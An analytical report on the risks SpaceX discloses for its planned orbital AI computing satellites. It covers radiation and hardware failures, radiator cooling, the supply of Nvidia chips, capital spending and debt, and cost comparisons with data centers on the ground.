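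Other tests point to problems in the parts around the processor. *Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator* (2026) describes a small AI accelerator on a commercial chip running the Linux operating system. Protons sometimes made the system unavailable and sometimes corrupted its output without warning. The paper recommends end-to-end checks on the content of results, and recovery procedures that reach every place where a corrupted state can persist. *Learning in Orbit* (2026) reports proton tests of seven storage drives by The Aerospace Corporation, a US research organization. At an altitude of 500 kilometers, one model would probably lock up about once every two years and need its power switched off and on. Operators can do this by remote command if the satellite's designers have planned for it.

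Most of these faults are temporary, and software can handle them. The tests suggest that commercial AI chips can survive the expected radiation dose for five years, but they do not show how often chips will fail permanently from all causes, including heat, worn joints and ordinary manufacturing defects.

### Failure without repair

In data centers on Earth, technicians replace failed processors. SpaceX warns that in orbit a failed component could cause "permanent capacity loss", faster depreciation or early hardware replacement. If 5 percent of the surviving processors fail each year, about 77 percent (0.95⁵) will still work after five years. The table shows how this share changes with the failure rate.

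| Processors failing each year | Still working after five years | Average over the five years | Extra processors needed at launch to end with full capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 90% | 95% | 11% |
| 5% | 77% | 88% | 29% |
| 10% | 59% | 78% | 69% |

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues call spare capacity the simplest answer to failures in orbit. Spares add mass, but SpaceX could leave them switched off until it needs them, so they would not require a larger solar array or radiator. The company could also leave failed computers unreplaced and sell a little less computing each year.

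SpaceX's plan to weed out weak processors on Earth should help, because electronic parts often fail either early in use or only after years. Screening cannot prevent failures that radiation or repeated heating causes later. The calculation also assumes that processors fail one at a time, but a satellite's processors share a power system, a cooling loop and communication links, and a fault in any of these could disable every processor at once. A broken pump that a technician on Earth might fix in an afternoon could end the satellite's working life in orbit.

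### Satellites and chips with different lifetimes

In the same risk factor, SpaceX writes that the useful life of its satellites is "inherently shorter" than that of the computer systems they carry. Replacing the satellites may therefore cut short the working life of the computers. This seems to conflict with AI chips' reputation for going out of date quickly. The Next Web puts the interval between new processor designs at two to three years, while Agüera y Arcas and colleagues assume a Starlink satellite lasts five years.

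The two claims can both be true because they concern different limits. A processor in good condition can keep calculating for much longer than five years, but a satellite runs out of propellant, its solar cells degrade, and its operator has to bring it down while it can still steer. A processor may also stop being worth its electricity long before it breaks, once newer ones do far more work with the same power. Nvidia advertises its Rubin processor for space as delivering up to 25 times the AI computing of the H100, which it introduced in 2022. That is the manufacturer's best case, but even a fraction of that improvement would lower the price an operator can charge for the use of an H100.

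So the mismatch matters only if customers will still pay to use five-year-old chips, because SpaceX would then destroy valuable computers whenever it retired a satellite. Otherwise, a satellite's five-year life costs SpaceX little, and the greater risk is that the chips become uncompetitive after three years. Computing has been scarce enough in 2026 that people still use older chips, but SpaceX would depend on the market in the early 2030s.

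When chips fail or go out of date, the operator of a ground data center can install new ones and keep the building, the power supply and much of the cooling. A satellite's solar array, radiator, lasers and processors are launched together and burn up together, so the first part to wear out or go out of date can determine how long the rest stay in use.

The satellites' short lives also limit the size of the fleet. If SpaceX launches 10 gigawatts a year and each satellite lasts five years, the fleet stops growing at 50 gigawatts, or about 333,000 AI1s. From the sixth year on, all 1,000 annual Starship flights would carry replacements. With 5 percent of processors failing each year, about 44 of the 50 gigawatts would be working at any one time. Extending the satellites' life to seven years would raise the limit to 70 gigawatts without adding flights, so durability is almost as valuable to SpaceX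 as launching more often.

### Getting rid of the heat

SpaceX mentions "thermal cycles" in its risk factor on the space environment, but not the need to remove heat from the processors continuously. It describes the radiators in the Business section, as part of the satellite's design. Outside observers give cooling more weight. *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?*, by the research organization Forethought, calls cooling "the most obvious physical blocker". Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in a keynote earlier in 2026 that "we have to figure out how to cool these systems out in space", according to isstracker.pl's *Nvidia unveils AI computing module for space-based data centers*.

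The size of the radiator follows from the Stefan–Boltzmann law. A surface gives off power per unit of area equal to

P/A = εσT⁴

where ε is the emissivity (1 for a perfect radiator, about 0.9 for a good coating), σ is a constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square meter per kelvin to the fourth power, and T is the temperature in kelvins. At 60°C, or 333 kelvins, the surface radiates about 630 watts per square meter. An AI1 that turns 150 kilowatts into heat would need about 240 square meters of radiating surface. A flat panel radiates from both sides, so a panel of 120 square meters would do, a little over a quarter of the area of the solar cells.

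Because the temperature enters to the fourth power, a hotter radiator can be much smaller.

| Radiator temperature | Power radiated per square meter | Radiating surface for 150 kilowatts | Two-sided panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20°C | 380 watts | 400 square meters | 200 square meters |
| 40°C | 490 watts | 310 square meters | 150 square meters |
| 60°C | 630 watts | 240 square meters | 120 square meters |
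| 80°C | 790 watts | 190 square meters | 95 square meters |
| 100°C | 990 watts | 150 square meters | 76 square meters |

These figures leave out the heat that the radiator absorbs. A panel that stands edge-on to the Sun and upright above the Earth takes in roughly 50 watts per square meter of the planet's infrared glow, which raises the radiator area needed from 240 square meters to about 260. Direct sunlight would add more heat. With a white coating that absorbs a fifth of the sunlight, the side facing the Sun would take in about 270 watts per square meter and lose more than 40 percent of its cooling. In the dawn-dusk orbit, the solar array can face the Sun while the radiator stays edge-on to it.

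A radiator this large is feasible. The main cooling system of the International Space Station can shed about 70 kilowatts, a little under half of what an AI1 needs to shed. Making the radiator light enough is harder. Kyber Galaxy weighs about half a ton, according to Faisal, which leaves about one ton of the AI1's 1.5-ton limit for everything else. If the radiator, with its pipes and coolant, weighs 5 kilograms per square meter of panel and the solar array weighs 1 kilogram per square meter, the radiator weighs 600 kilograms and the array 440. Those assumptions are light compared with most hardware flown so far, but they still put the satellite over its limit before SpaceX adds a frame, lasers or thrusters.

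Running the radiator at 80°C would save about 125 kilograms on the same assumptions. But heat flows only from hot to cold, so the chips must be hotter than the radiator, and hotter chips wear out sooner. The lighter satellite would therefore have more failures that nobody can repair.

Engineers have proposed several ways around this. *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (2026) proposes building solar cells, processors and radiators into the same panels. Heat would then travel only a short way from each chip, which would reduce the need for heavy plumbing. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues also expect mass production to lead to integrated designs, after a first generation with conventional heat pipes and radiators. *Space-CIM* (2026) proposes chips that calculate inside their memory, to reduce heat at its source. These chips would differ from the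 Nvidia processors that SpaceX has chosen.

Experience in orbit so far is less encouraging. Maxwell reports that Google's first Suncatcher satellite passes heat from its chips through layers of conductive material to a radiator panel, and that the chips can run for only about 15 minutes before they must cool down. *Google's strangest data center experiment is finally leaving Earth* (Udinmwen, 2026) suggests that heat could become Google's biggest obstacle. However, Google put its chips into a ready-made satellite from the Earth-imaging company Planet to launch sooner, so the limit reflects that satellite's small radiator. SpaceX is designing the AI1 around its cooling system. Physics allows the AI1 to run continuously, but its ability to do so at 1.5 metric tons is unproven.

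### Earlier AI hardware in orbit

SpaceX tells investors that it has never operated or attempted to operate orbital AI compute, and that "no one else has" either. The claim about others was already wrong when SpaceX wrote it. In November 2025, four months before the date on SpaceX's confidential draft, the American startup Starcloud launched Starcloud-1, a test satellite with an Nvidia H100, and ran a Google AI model on it, according to Particle News. *Space-CIM* counts this as the first use of an H100 in space and adds that the chip also trained nanoGPT, a small language model.

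In May 2025, two Chinese organizations, the company ADA Space and the research institute Zhejiang Lab, launched the first 12 satellites of their Three-Body Computing Constellation, which they designed to run AI models in orbit and exchange data by laser. Satellites with much smaller AI chips have sorted their own images since at least 2020.

The risk factor does not restrict "orbital AI compute" to, say, commercial data centers in space, and it covers even attempts. SpaceX could defend its statement under that narrower meaning, since nobody had built such a data center. Running a single H100, which draws at most 700 watts, less than a two-hundredth of the AI1's power, provides little evidence about cooling 72 processors at once. SpaceX could accurately have said that nobody had operated AI computers in orbit at anything like the planned scale. The mistake exaggerates the plan's novelty, and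 therefore its risk, so it is unlikely to have persuaded anyone to buy shares.

SpaceX also states that nobody has tested the effect of space conditions on such AI infrastructure. Google had published its proton tests by then, but a beam on the ground reproduces only one hazard at a time. On October 1, 2026, a SpaceX Falcon 9 carried Google's satellite into orbit with four of Google's AI chips, which it calls tensor processing units (TPUs). *We’ve received our first response from the Project Suncatcher prototype satellite* (Beals, 2026) announced that by the end of the month the satellite had returned "the first-ever AI response from a data center class TPU in orbit". The response shows that the hardware can survive a launch and work afterward. *As companies pour billions into Earth-based AI infrastructure* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Google plans a year of experiments. These should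 give the first long record of errors from data center chips in orbit.

SpaceX's own progress since the share sale has been in design. On August 4 it announced that Nvidia would help design the computer for its AI satellites, now called Starmind, according to Arkolith's *SpaceX Puts Nvidia's Rubin Chips Into Orbit*. The two companies presented the result, Kyber Galaxy, on December 1. It has 72 Rubin AI processors and 36 Vera central processors, the same as one of Nvidia's racks for ground data centers, and the companies aim to make it a third of that rack's mass and volume, according to GeekRadar's *NVIDIA’s Kyber Galaxy fits 72 GPUs into a smaller box* (2026). Faisal reports that the hardware tolerates radiation and can recover from bit flips, and that its first launch is due in 2027.

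As far as public reports show, SpaceX had not run an AI processor in orbit by early December 2026. If Kyber Galaxy flies in 2027 and deployment begins in 2028, engineers will have about a year of results before they commit to a design, which is long enough to measure bit flips and test the radiator. If parts began to fail in the third or fourth year, SpaceX would already have launched many more satellites with the same parts.

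## The supply of chips and capital

SpaceX plans to put a computer with 72 Nvidia processors in each AI satellite, so its need for chips grows with the fleet. It warns in its risk factor on AI infrastructure that orbital computing at scale requires "significantly more" AI chips "than are currently available to us".

Moving data centers to orbit does not ease the shortage of chips. A satellite needs no grid connection or cooling water, which SpaceX lists as limits on its ground data centers, but it needs the same processors. Moving to orbit therefore helps only if power on Earth runs short before chips do.

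### How SpaceX gets its chips

SpaceX buys all its AI processors through individual purchase orders and has no long-term contracts with its direct chip suppliers. Each order covers a particular delivery and doesn't guarantee supply in later years. The suppliers also sell to SpaceX's competitors. SpaceX warns that they could serve those competitors first, raise prices at short notice, demand large prepayments or deliver less than it ordered.

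SpaceX's chip suppliers depend on a small group of advanced factories. Nvidia, for example, designs its processors but relies on other companies to make them. SpaceX mentions limited factory capacity, shortages of silicon wafers and rare earths, geopolitical tension and natural disasters. Any of these could affect all of Nvidia's customers at once, and paying more would not help SpaceX if the chips did not exist.

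In August 2026, Musk told analysts that SpaceX would "build exclusively on NVIDIA" and expected to receive a "very significant percent" of Nvidia's processors in 2027, according to SpaceX's (2026) transcript. Buying only from Nvidia may well give SpaceX higher priority for its chips, but Musk called the arrangement an understanding, and it leaves SpaceX without a second supplier.

Musk also said on the August call that memory was the limiting factor for AI computing, with output growing by about 20 percent a year and demand by 200 percent. At 20 percent a year, output takes nearly 13 years to grow tenfold. In October he said that power, cooling and other infrastructure held back AI more than chips did, according to a Chinese version of that call, 金融界's *SpaceX(SPCX.US)Q3电话会* (2026). A shortage of power and cooling on the ground would favor orbit, but SpaceX intends to add 20 gigawatts of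 both on Earth in 2027 for about 10 gigawatts of new computing, which would be enough for every chip it can buy that year.

### How many chips the plan needs

An AI1's 150 kilowatts works out to about 2.1 kilowatts for each of its 72 processors, including a share of the power for the central processors, networking and pumps.

The satellite figure for power per chip is reasonable when compared with SpaceX's ground data centers. Musk expected to install about 200,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, the generation before Rubin, in each of the last three months of 2026. EconoTimes' *SpaceX Spending Tops Revenue by $5 Billion* (2026) puts ground capacity at 1.7 gigawatts in September, and that capacity was to rise to between 2.5 and 3 gigawatts over those three months. The increase works out to 1.3 to 2.2 kilowatts per chip.

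| New capacity in orbit | Processors | Time to acquire them at 200,000 a month |
|---|---|---|
| 100 megawatts | 48,000 | 1 week |
| 1 gigawatt | 480,000 | 2.4 months |
| 10 gigawatts | 4.8 million | 2 years |
| 100 gigawatts | 48 million | 20 years |

Chip supply should not delay a first fleet, since a week's deliveries would fill nearly 700 satellites. Supply becomes a problem at 10 gigawatts a year, which would take twice as many processors as SpaceX now receives for its whole business. The full target would take 48 million processors, 20 times what SpaceX now receives, plus another 14 million as spares to offset a failure rate of 5 percent a year.

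Musk's remark about Nvidia allows a rough comparison with the industry's output. In August, Musk expected SpaceX to have close to 10 gigawatts by the end of 2027, up from about 2 gigawatts a year earlier. The additional 8 gigawatts would take about 3.8 million processors, but Musk did not say what share of Nvidia's production that would be. If it were a third, Nvidia would make about 11.5 million processors in 2027, and SpaceX's full orbital target would take four times that many every year. If it were half, the target would take six times Nvidia's output. Other companies also make AI chips, but they have their own customers, and SpaceX has chosen not to buy from them.

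Even the plans for data centers on the ground seem to exceed the supply of chips. In October, Musk talked of continuing at 200,000 processors a month through 2027. That is 2.4 million a year, or about 5 gigawatts at 2.1 kilowatts each, half of the 10 gigawatts he was "fairly confident" of adding. According to EconoTimes, Morgan Stanley expects SpaceX to pass 8 gigawatts in total by the end of 2027, about what it would reach at 200,000 processors a month.

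Satellites will have to compete with those data centers for processors. SpaceX intends to use the same new Nvidia computer on the ground and in orbit. Its chief financial officer, Bret Johnsen, said in August that new computing capacity on the ground was paying for itself in less than a year. While chips are scarce and computing prices stay that high, launching a computer means giving up income that SpaceX could earn sooner and with less risk on Earth.

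### Terafab

SpaceX plans to address the shortage with Terafab. The company says in the risk factor that Terafab may miss its schedule or fail, and that it may then have no other source of enough chips for orbital computing. It expects to keep buying a significant portion of its hardware from others even if Terafab works.

SpaceX has a framework agreement with Tesla, Musk's electric car company, but neither Tesla nor the chipmaker Intel has to stay in the project, and the partners may never sign definitive agreements. Losing Intel would probably hurt the project most, because it is the only one of the three companies with long experience of mass-producing advanced processors.

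Wheatley (2026), in *SpaceX's stock soars as Elon Musk reveals crushing earnings and revenue beat*, reports that the boards of SpaceX and Tesla have set up a special committee to examine a merger. A merger would remove the risk of Tesla walking away from Terafab, but Intel could still leave. Musk said the merger was not certain and would need shareholders' support.

By late September, workers had poured concrete foundations at the Terafab site in Texas and were clearing more land, according to Jin (2026) in *Крупнейший в мире завод по производству чипов Terafab*. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's massive Terafab chip-making facility starts to take shape* puts the planned manufacturing space at 100 million square feet and the initial investment at $16.8 billion. That is $168 per square foot, closer to the price of an ordinary commercial building than that of a chip factory, so the initial sum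 can equip only a small part of the site. When an analyst asked about Terafab's capital needs in August, Johnsen gave no figure.

Musk now hopes Terafab will reach volume production by the third quarter of 2028 but has put "big error bars" on the date, according to Reuters' *SpaceX and Tesla's Terafab Targets 2028 For Volume Chip Production, Says Musk* (2026). The eventual goal is to make enough chips each year for 1 terawatt of computing, ten times SpaceX's orbital target. Terafab could meet that target at a tenth of its planned output if every chip went to satellites, but it is also meant to supply robots and other AI systems.

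On that schedule, Terafab comes too late for the first AI satellites, which SpaceX expects to start launching in 2027. Terafab's chips would also need their own radiation tests and a new onboard computer, since SpaceX has designed the current one around Nvidia's chips. For the rest of this decade, orbital computing will probably depend on how many processors Nvidia can supply.

### Spending and cash

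SpaceX expects to increase its capital spending substantially, meaning spending on things that last, such as buildings, rockets and computers. It warns investors that its estimates may be wrong because many of the products involved are "novel and untested". It also expects to spend heavily for years before its AI products and its plans for industry in space become profitable, "which may never occur".

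Before the IPO, the company was spending far more than it earned. In the first quarter of 2026, its capital spending was $10.1 billion, including $7.7 billion on AI, while its operations generated $1.0 billion in cash, leaving a gap of $9.1 billion. In 2025, it spent $20.7 billion, including $12.7 billion on AI, according to *The Eye-Watering Sum SpaceX Spent Last Year Reveals What’s Really Coming Next* (Phillips, 2026).

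Spending has since risen much further.

| Quarter of 2026 | Capital spending | Part spent on AI | Revenue | Ground computing at end of quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $10.1 billion | $7.7 billion | $4.7 billion | 1.0 gigawatt |
| Second | $18.4 billion | $15.8 billion | $7.8 billion | 1.4 gigawatts |
| Third | $19.6 billion | $16.4 billion | $14.6 billion | 1.7 gigawatts |
| Fourth (company forecast) | $35–40 billion | Not given | Not given | 2.5–3 gigawatts |

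If the forecast holds, SpaceX will have $83–88 billion in capital spending in 2026, so the $85.7 billion it received from the IPO would cover roughly one year.

The warning about inaccurate estimates proved justified almost immediately. Analysts had expected $13.2 billion of capital spending in the second quarter, according to Fortune (2026), and the shares fell after SpaceX reported $18.4 billion. Johnsen then told analysts to expect similar amounts in each of the next two quarters, but eleven weeks later SpaceX forecast about twice that for the fourth quarter. SpaceX had chosen to build faster, as it had told investors it might at any time, but for shareholders the extra spending has the same effect on cash as a cost overrun would.

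SpaceX had $100 billion in cash and marketable securities at the end of June and $51.3 billion in cash and equivalents at the end of September. The second measure is narrower, so the difference overstates how much the company spent. Its adjusted earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortization were $8.8 billion in the third quarter. If operations bring in about that much cash again, the forecast spending of $35–40 billion would leave a gap of $26–31 billion in one quarter. The $51.3 billion would cover less than two such quarters.

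### Orbit's share of the spending

SpaceX divides its accounts into Space, Connectivity and AI, and does not report capital spending on orbital computing separately. Its capital spending in the second quarter was $15.8 billion for AI, $1.4 billion for Connectivity and $1.2 billion for Space, according to the venture investor Tomasz Tunguz.

SpaceX must have spent nearly all of its AI money on ground computing so far, since it added 0.7 gigawatts there between March and September and had no AI satellites in orbit. The accounts do not show how much of the remainder supports orbital computing, because spending on Starship and satellite design also serves Starlink. The cost of engineers designing the new satellites may also be recorded as research and development instead of capital spending. The quarterly totals therefore cannot show whether SpaceX is investing enough in orbital computing to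 begin launching AI satellites in 2027, as it now plans.

The warning that profit may never come has the same problem. The AI segment, which SpaceX now calls Super Intelligence, made an operating profit of $431 million in the third quarter after losing $1.26 billion in the second. *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026) attributes the growth in AI revenue, none of which comes from orbit, to leases of computing capacity, the Grok models and the purchase of Cursor, a company that makes AI coding tools.

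The AI segment's profit could also shrink as SpaceX depreciates its recent equipment purchases, which means spreading their cost over their useful life. Spread over five years, the third quarter's $16.4 billion of AI spending would add about $820 million of depreciation to each quarter, nearly twice the segment's operating profit. Revenue has to keep rising quickly to cover these added charges.

### Borrowing and selling more shares

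SpaceX owed $29.1 billion in principal at the end of March. In June it sold $25 billion of bonds at an average interest rate of 5.855 percent and used part of the money to repay a $20 billion bridge loan, a short-term loan meant to last until a company arranges longer-term funding. The bonds cost SpaceX about $1.5 billion a year in interest. They fall due in 11.7 years on average, which gives the company time, but some lenders have since become warier. Tunguz reports that all the bonds later traded below face value, with those due in 2056 at 90.7 cents on the dollar.

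The next round of borrowing could cost more. EconoTimes' *SpaceX Reports $19.593 Billion in Third-Quarter Capital Spending* (2026) summarizes press reports that SpaceX has been negotiating $40 billion of financing for Nvidia chips. The debt backed by chips was expected to yield 7.75 percent, and its lowest-rated part 8.3 percent, but turmoil in the credit markets had reopened talks about the price. SpaceX had not announced the deal in its earnings release or quarterly report. At 7.75 percent, the interest would come to $3.1 billion a year. SpaceX could pay that if its operating profit stayed at the third quarter's $2.8 billion, but less easily if the price of rented computing fell.

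SpaceX could also raise money by selling shares, but it warns that this could significantly dilute existing shareholders, leaving each with a smaller part of the company. SpaceX's *Form 10-Q* (2026) lists about 13.6 billion shares in October. At the November 12 closing price of $139.94, raising $40 billion would take 286 million new shares and dilute existing holders by about 2 percent. The high share price makes this a cheap source of money for now, but SpaceX would need the money most if AI revenue disappointed, and the share price would probably fall in that case.

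The ground data centers planned for 2027 could use up all of these funding sources before orbital computing needs large sums. SpaceX spent $32.2 billion on AI in the second and third quarters while adding 0.7 gigawatts, although some of that paid for equipment not yet in service. Even at half that cost per gigawatt, adding 10 gigawatts would take $230 billion, more than two and a half times the proceeds of the IPO. SpaceX expects rapid growth to pay for much of this. It has said its annualized revenue could reach $500 billion to $1 trillion by the end of 2027, up from $58 billion in the third quarter. If revenue comes close to that range, ground data centers could finance the satellites. If it falls well short, SpaceX will have to cut something, and the satellites are easier to postpone than data centers that already have paying customers.

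## Cost compared with data centers on the ground

Even with enough chips and money, SpaceX must sell computing from orbit at a price that covers its cost. In a risk factor whose heading includes the words "may not achieve commercial viability," SpaceX describes three ways the business could fail, only one of which is about the satellites.

### Expensive satellites, cheap energy or weak demand

SpaceX may never turn orbital computing into a commercial product. It tells investors that its plans "have not yet been proven at commercial scale, or at all". Some problems may appear only during testing, and the work may take more money and people than SpaceX expects. Even a satellite that works perfectly could fail commercially if it costs more to build and launch than customers will pay for its computing.

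Energy on Earth may become cheaper or easier to get. SpaceX says the viability of orbital computing depends partly on the cost advantage of solar power in space, which advances in nuclear energy, for example, could reduce. New reactors are unlikely to do so soon. *To Boldly Go* (Nishball, Myana and Holbrook, 2026), a cost study from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, forecasts that small reactors built beside data centers will supply perhaps 1 to 3 gigawatts some time after 2030. Gas turbines, solar panels and batteries, which need no breakthrough, are a more immediate threat to that advantage.

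SpaceX also warns that if demand for AI grows more slowly than it expects, "existing terrestrial data centers" could be enough, even if orbital computing proves viable. This could happen without a fall in demand, because capacity on the ground is growing too. Nishball and colleagues calculate that data center capacity outside China could rise from 89 gigawatts in 2026 to as much as 338 gigawatts in 2030. SpaceX is itself adding to that total. The more capacity companies build on the ground before Starship flies often, the less they will need in orbit.

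Cheap energy on Earth or weak demand for AI could therefore make the business fail even if every satellite worked. SpaceX can respond to high costs with better engineering, but it has little control over energy prices or demand.

### The value of free electricity

One kilowatt of computing running continuously for five years uses 43,800 kilowatt-hours. At an assumed price of 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, that electricity costs about $2,630. An operator saves this amount by using free sunlight, before paying for anything in orbit.

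If the satellite weighs 20 kilograms for each kilowatt of computing, an AI1 would weigh three metric tons, twice its weight under SpaceX's planning ratio. This assumption is in line with current Starlink satellites, which Agüera y Arcas and colleagues estimate weigh 575 kilograms and generate about 28 kilowatts each. Dividing the electricity savings of $2,630 per kilowatt by 20 gives about $130 per kilogram. If launch costs more than that, the operator spends more on launch than it saves on electricity.

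Forethought estimates that launch now costs about $1,500 per kilogram, or $30,000 per kilowatt, which is 11 times what a data center in orbit would save on electricity. For the saving to cover the launch cost, launch would have to cost no more than about $130 per kilogram. That limit would double to about $260 if SpaceX achieved its ratio of 10 kilograms per kilowatt, and double again if electricity on the ground cost 12 cents per kilowatt-hour.

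Agüera y Arcas and colleagues make a similar comparison in their paper on Google's Project Suncatcher. At $200 per kilogram, launching a satellite like today's Starlinks would cost about $810 per kilowatt for each year of its life. Data centers in the United States spend between $570 and $3,000 a year on electricity for each kilowatt of computing. The launch cost falls within that range, so it would no longer rule out orbital computing. But the comparison leaves out the cost of the satellite and of the buildings a ground operator needs, and they describe it as a feasibility check rather than a full economic analysis.

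### The full cost of a kilowatt

A fairer comparison includes the whole facility on each side, which on the ground means a building, cooling equipment, transformers and a grid connection. Nishball and colleagues put the cost at $12 million to $15 million per megawatt for a site with grid power. The midpoint is $13,500 per kilowatt. A ground facility lasts about 15 years, so five years of use accounts for a third of its cost, or $4,500 per kilowatt. A satellite with a five-year life has to earn back its entire cost in that time.

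The table leaves out the chips because they cost about the same in both places. Nishball and colleagues price the computers for a small 30.5-kilowatt cluster at $981,000 in orbit and $986,000 on the ground, or roughly $32,000 per kilowatt.

| Cost per kilowatt over five years | Ground | Orbit, launch at $100 per kg | Orbit, launch at $1,500 per kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity for the computers, at 6 cents (assumed) | $2,630 | – | – |
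| Electricity for cooling and losses, 20% extra (assumed) | $530 | – | – |
| Building, cooling, power equipment, grid connection | $4,500 | – | – |
| Launch, at 20 kg per kilowatt (assumed) | – | $2,000 | $30,000 |
| Satellite without its computer (assumed) | – | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Extra capacity to make up for failures, 14% | – | $980 | $4,900 |
| Staff and operations (assumed) | $500 | $500 | $500 |
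| **Total without chips** | **$8,160** | **$8,480** | **$40,400** |

The 14 percent for failures is based on losing 5 percent of the processors each year, which leaves an average of 88 percent working over five years. The $500 for operations in orbit is plausible only if thousands of satellites share control rooms and ground stations. Nishball and colleagues estimate that operations would cost about $8,200 for a single small cluster in 2026.

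At a launch cost of $100 per kilogram, the total costs in orbit and on the ground are only 4 percent apart. At today's launch cost, a data center in orbit is five times as expensive as one on the ground, excluding chips. Adding $32,000 of chips per kilowatt to both lowers the ratio to 1.8, but the operator still pays about $32,000 more per kilowatt in orbit.

Not having to build a data center on the ground saves $4,500, more than the $3,160 saved on electricity, although SpaceX emphasizes sunlight in its case for orbit.

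Identical chips can also cost more to finance in orbit. Nishball and colleagues assume that investors would want a return of 15 percent a year from an unproven orbital project, compared with 10.3 percent from one on the ground. On the computers alone, that difference adds 19 cents per processor per hour, or about $4,400 per kilowatt over five years, which is more than the whole saving on electricity. They expect the gap in returns to close within about ten years as investors gain confidence. The price of the computers could also differ at first, because Nvidia made Kyber Galaxy specifically for space (Udinmwen, 2026, *Nvidia and SpaceX want to put 72-GPU Kyber Galaxy in low Earth*). SpaceX's plan to use the same computer on the ground should limit that difference.

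### Which inputs decide the result

Under the assumptions in the table, data centers in orbit and on the ground cost the same when launch costs about $85 per kilogram. Changing one assumption at a time greatly changes that break-even price.

| Change | Break-even launch cost per kg |
|---|---|
| No change | $85 |
| Satellite weighs 10 kg per kilowatt (SpaceX's ratio) | $170 |
| Satellite without its computer costs $2,500 per kilowatt | $210 |
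| Satellite without its computer costs $10,000 per kilowatt | None; orbit costs more even if launch is free |
| Ground electricity costs 12 cents | $225 |
| Ground electricity costs 3 cents | $17 |
| Ground facility costs $20,000 per kilowatt | $180 |
| 10% of processors fail each year | $50 |

The price of the satellite matters as much as the price of launch, though it gets less attention. Under these assumptions, a data center in orbit can match the cost of one on the ground only if the satellite costs less than about $6,700 per kilowatt. For an AI1, that is about $1 million to cover the solar array, radiator, lasers, thrusters and frame. Nishball and colleagues estimate that such hardware costs about $49,000 per kilowatt in 2026. Their estimate is for a small cluster with current technology, and SpaceX already mass-produces satellites, but the company would still need to cut the cost to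 about a seventh of that figure.

Electricity is a small part of the total cost of a data center on the ground, but halving its price would almost eliminate the economic case for orbit, even on assumptions that favor orbit. To break even, launch costs would have to fall to $17 per kilogram, close to the $13 that Forethought calculates for propellant and ground operations alone. SpaceX's warning about cheap energy on Earth is therefore more serious than electricity's share of the cost suggests.

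To launch at $85 per kilogram, SpaceX would have to fly each rocket many times. Forethought estimates a cost of $93 per kilogram if every booster and ship flies ten times and carries 150 metric tons per flight. At SpaceX's planning figure of 100 metric tons, the same flight would cost $140 per kilogram. Each vehicle would have to fly about 25 times to bring the cost down to $76.

These figures compare a new satellite with a new data center. A company that already owns a building with power and cooling pays only for electricity and staff, which come to $3,660 per kilowatt over five years. That is less than half the cost of a new satellite with launch at $100 per kilogram. If demand slowed, owners of half-empty data centers could undercut new satellites even after SpaceX had matched the cost of new data centers. SpaceX would probably keep its existing satellites running, because they cost little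 to operate, but it would have no reason to launch more and might not recover what it had spent.

### Published estimates

Computing in orbit would cost much more than computing on the ground at today's launch costs, according to nearly all independent estimates. Nishball and colleagues calculate that an hour's use of one Nvidia B300 processor costs $8.64 in orbit and $2.37 on the ground. Allowing for outages and for spares to replace failed chips raises the figures to $10.91 and $2.49.

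Two consulting firms found smaller gaps. BCG estimates 20-year costs of $660 million to $750 million per megawatt in orbit, compared with $230 million to $300 million on the ground. Bain estimates that a 100-megawatt system in orbit would cost roughly 50 percent more per kilowatt than a similar ground facility. Forethought considers a future with cheaper launches. It estimates that a gigawatt would cost $37.6 billion over five years on the ground with grid power. In orbit, it would cost $48.2 billion with launch at $250 per kilogram and $35.0 billion at $100, although the $100 case also assumes lighter hardware.

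| Estimate, including chips | Launch cost per kg | Orbit relative to ground | When costs could match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nishball and colleagues | $1,400–1,800 | 4.4 times | About 2040, or the early 2030s if ground capacity runs short |
| BCG | $1,500 | 2.5–3 times | Not within a decade on its main forecast; 1.1 times in its best case |
| Bain | $600 | 1.5 times | Mid-2030s, with launch at $50–100 |
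| Forethought, conservative case | $250 | 1.3 times | – |
| Forethought, median case | $100 | 0.9 times | 2029–2031, if Starship stays on schedule |

Launch costs explain part of the spread. Bain's $600 per kilogram works out to about $14 million for a Falcon 9 carrying 23 metric tons. That is far below what SpaceX charges customers, so it is probably closer to SpaceX's own cost per flight. It is the right figure for SpaceX's own satellites, but a competitor such as Starcloud has to buy its launches and would pay the customer price.

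The ratio also depends on whether an estimate includes chips. Andrew McCalip, who heads research and development at the space manufacturer Varda, maintains a public cost model. According to TechTarget, its July 2026 estimate for one gigawatt over five years was $51.1 billion in orbit and $15.9 billion on the ground. The ground figure is too low to include the chips. McCalip's ratio of 3.2 looks worse for orbit than BCG's, but the difference of about $35,000 per kilowatt is close to the $32,000 calculated above.

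Estimates of failures differ even more. Chips make up about half of BCG's orbital total, or about $350 million per megawatt. That exceeds BCG's entire cost for the ground, so BCG probably assumes that an operator in orbit has to buy many more chips. It considers failure rates as high as 30 percent and notes that a fault may force the operator to retire a whole satellite. Forethought assumes that 9 percent of chips fail each year and adds 38 percent to the cost of everything except the chips. At that failure rate, a fleet would average about 80 percent of its original computing capacity over five years, so adding 25 percent would be enough to deliver the same total work.

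Academic papers also find that data centers in orbit are not yet competitive. *Orbital Data Centers* (2026) concludes that general computing for users on Earth becomes credible only when several conditions are met at once, including light satellites that last long and are heavily used, and very low launch and building costs. This fits the break-even table, where improving one input is rarely enough if another gets worse. *Deep Tech to Space* (2026), which drew on a study funded by the European Space Agency, reaches a similar conclusion about today's costs but leaves a full comparison, including revenue, to future work.

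Supporters are more optimistic about cost. Starcloud proposes to dock modules of about 40 megawatts to a central structure with one large solar array, so that the chips can share fast physical connections. Starcloud would have to assemble this structure in orbit, while SpaceX's separate satellites would not need such assembly. Forethought thinks Starcloud's published cost estimates are too low, but acknowledges that Starcloud may have engineering ideas that Forethought has not accounted for.

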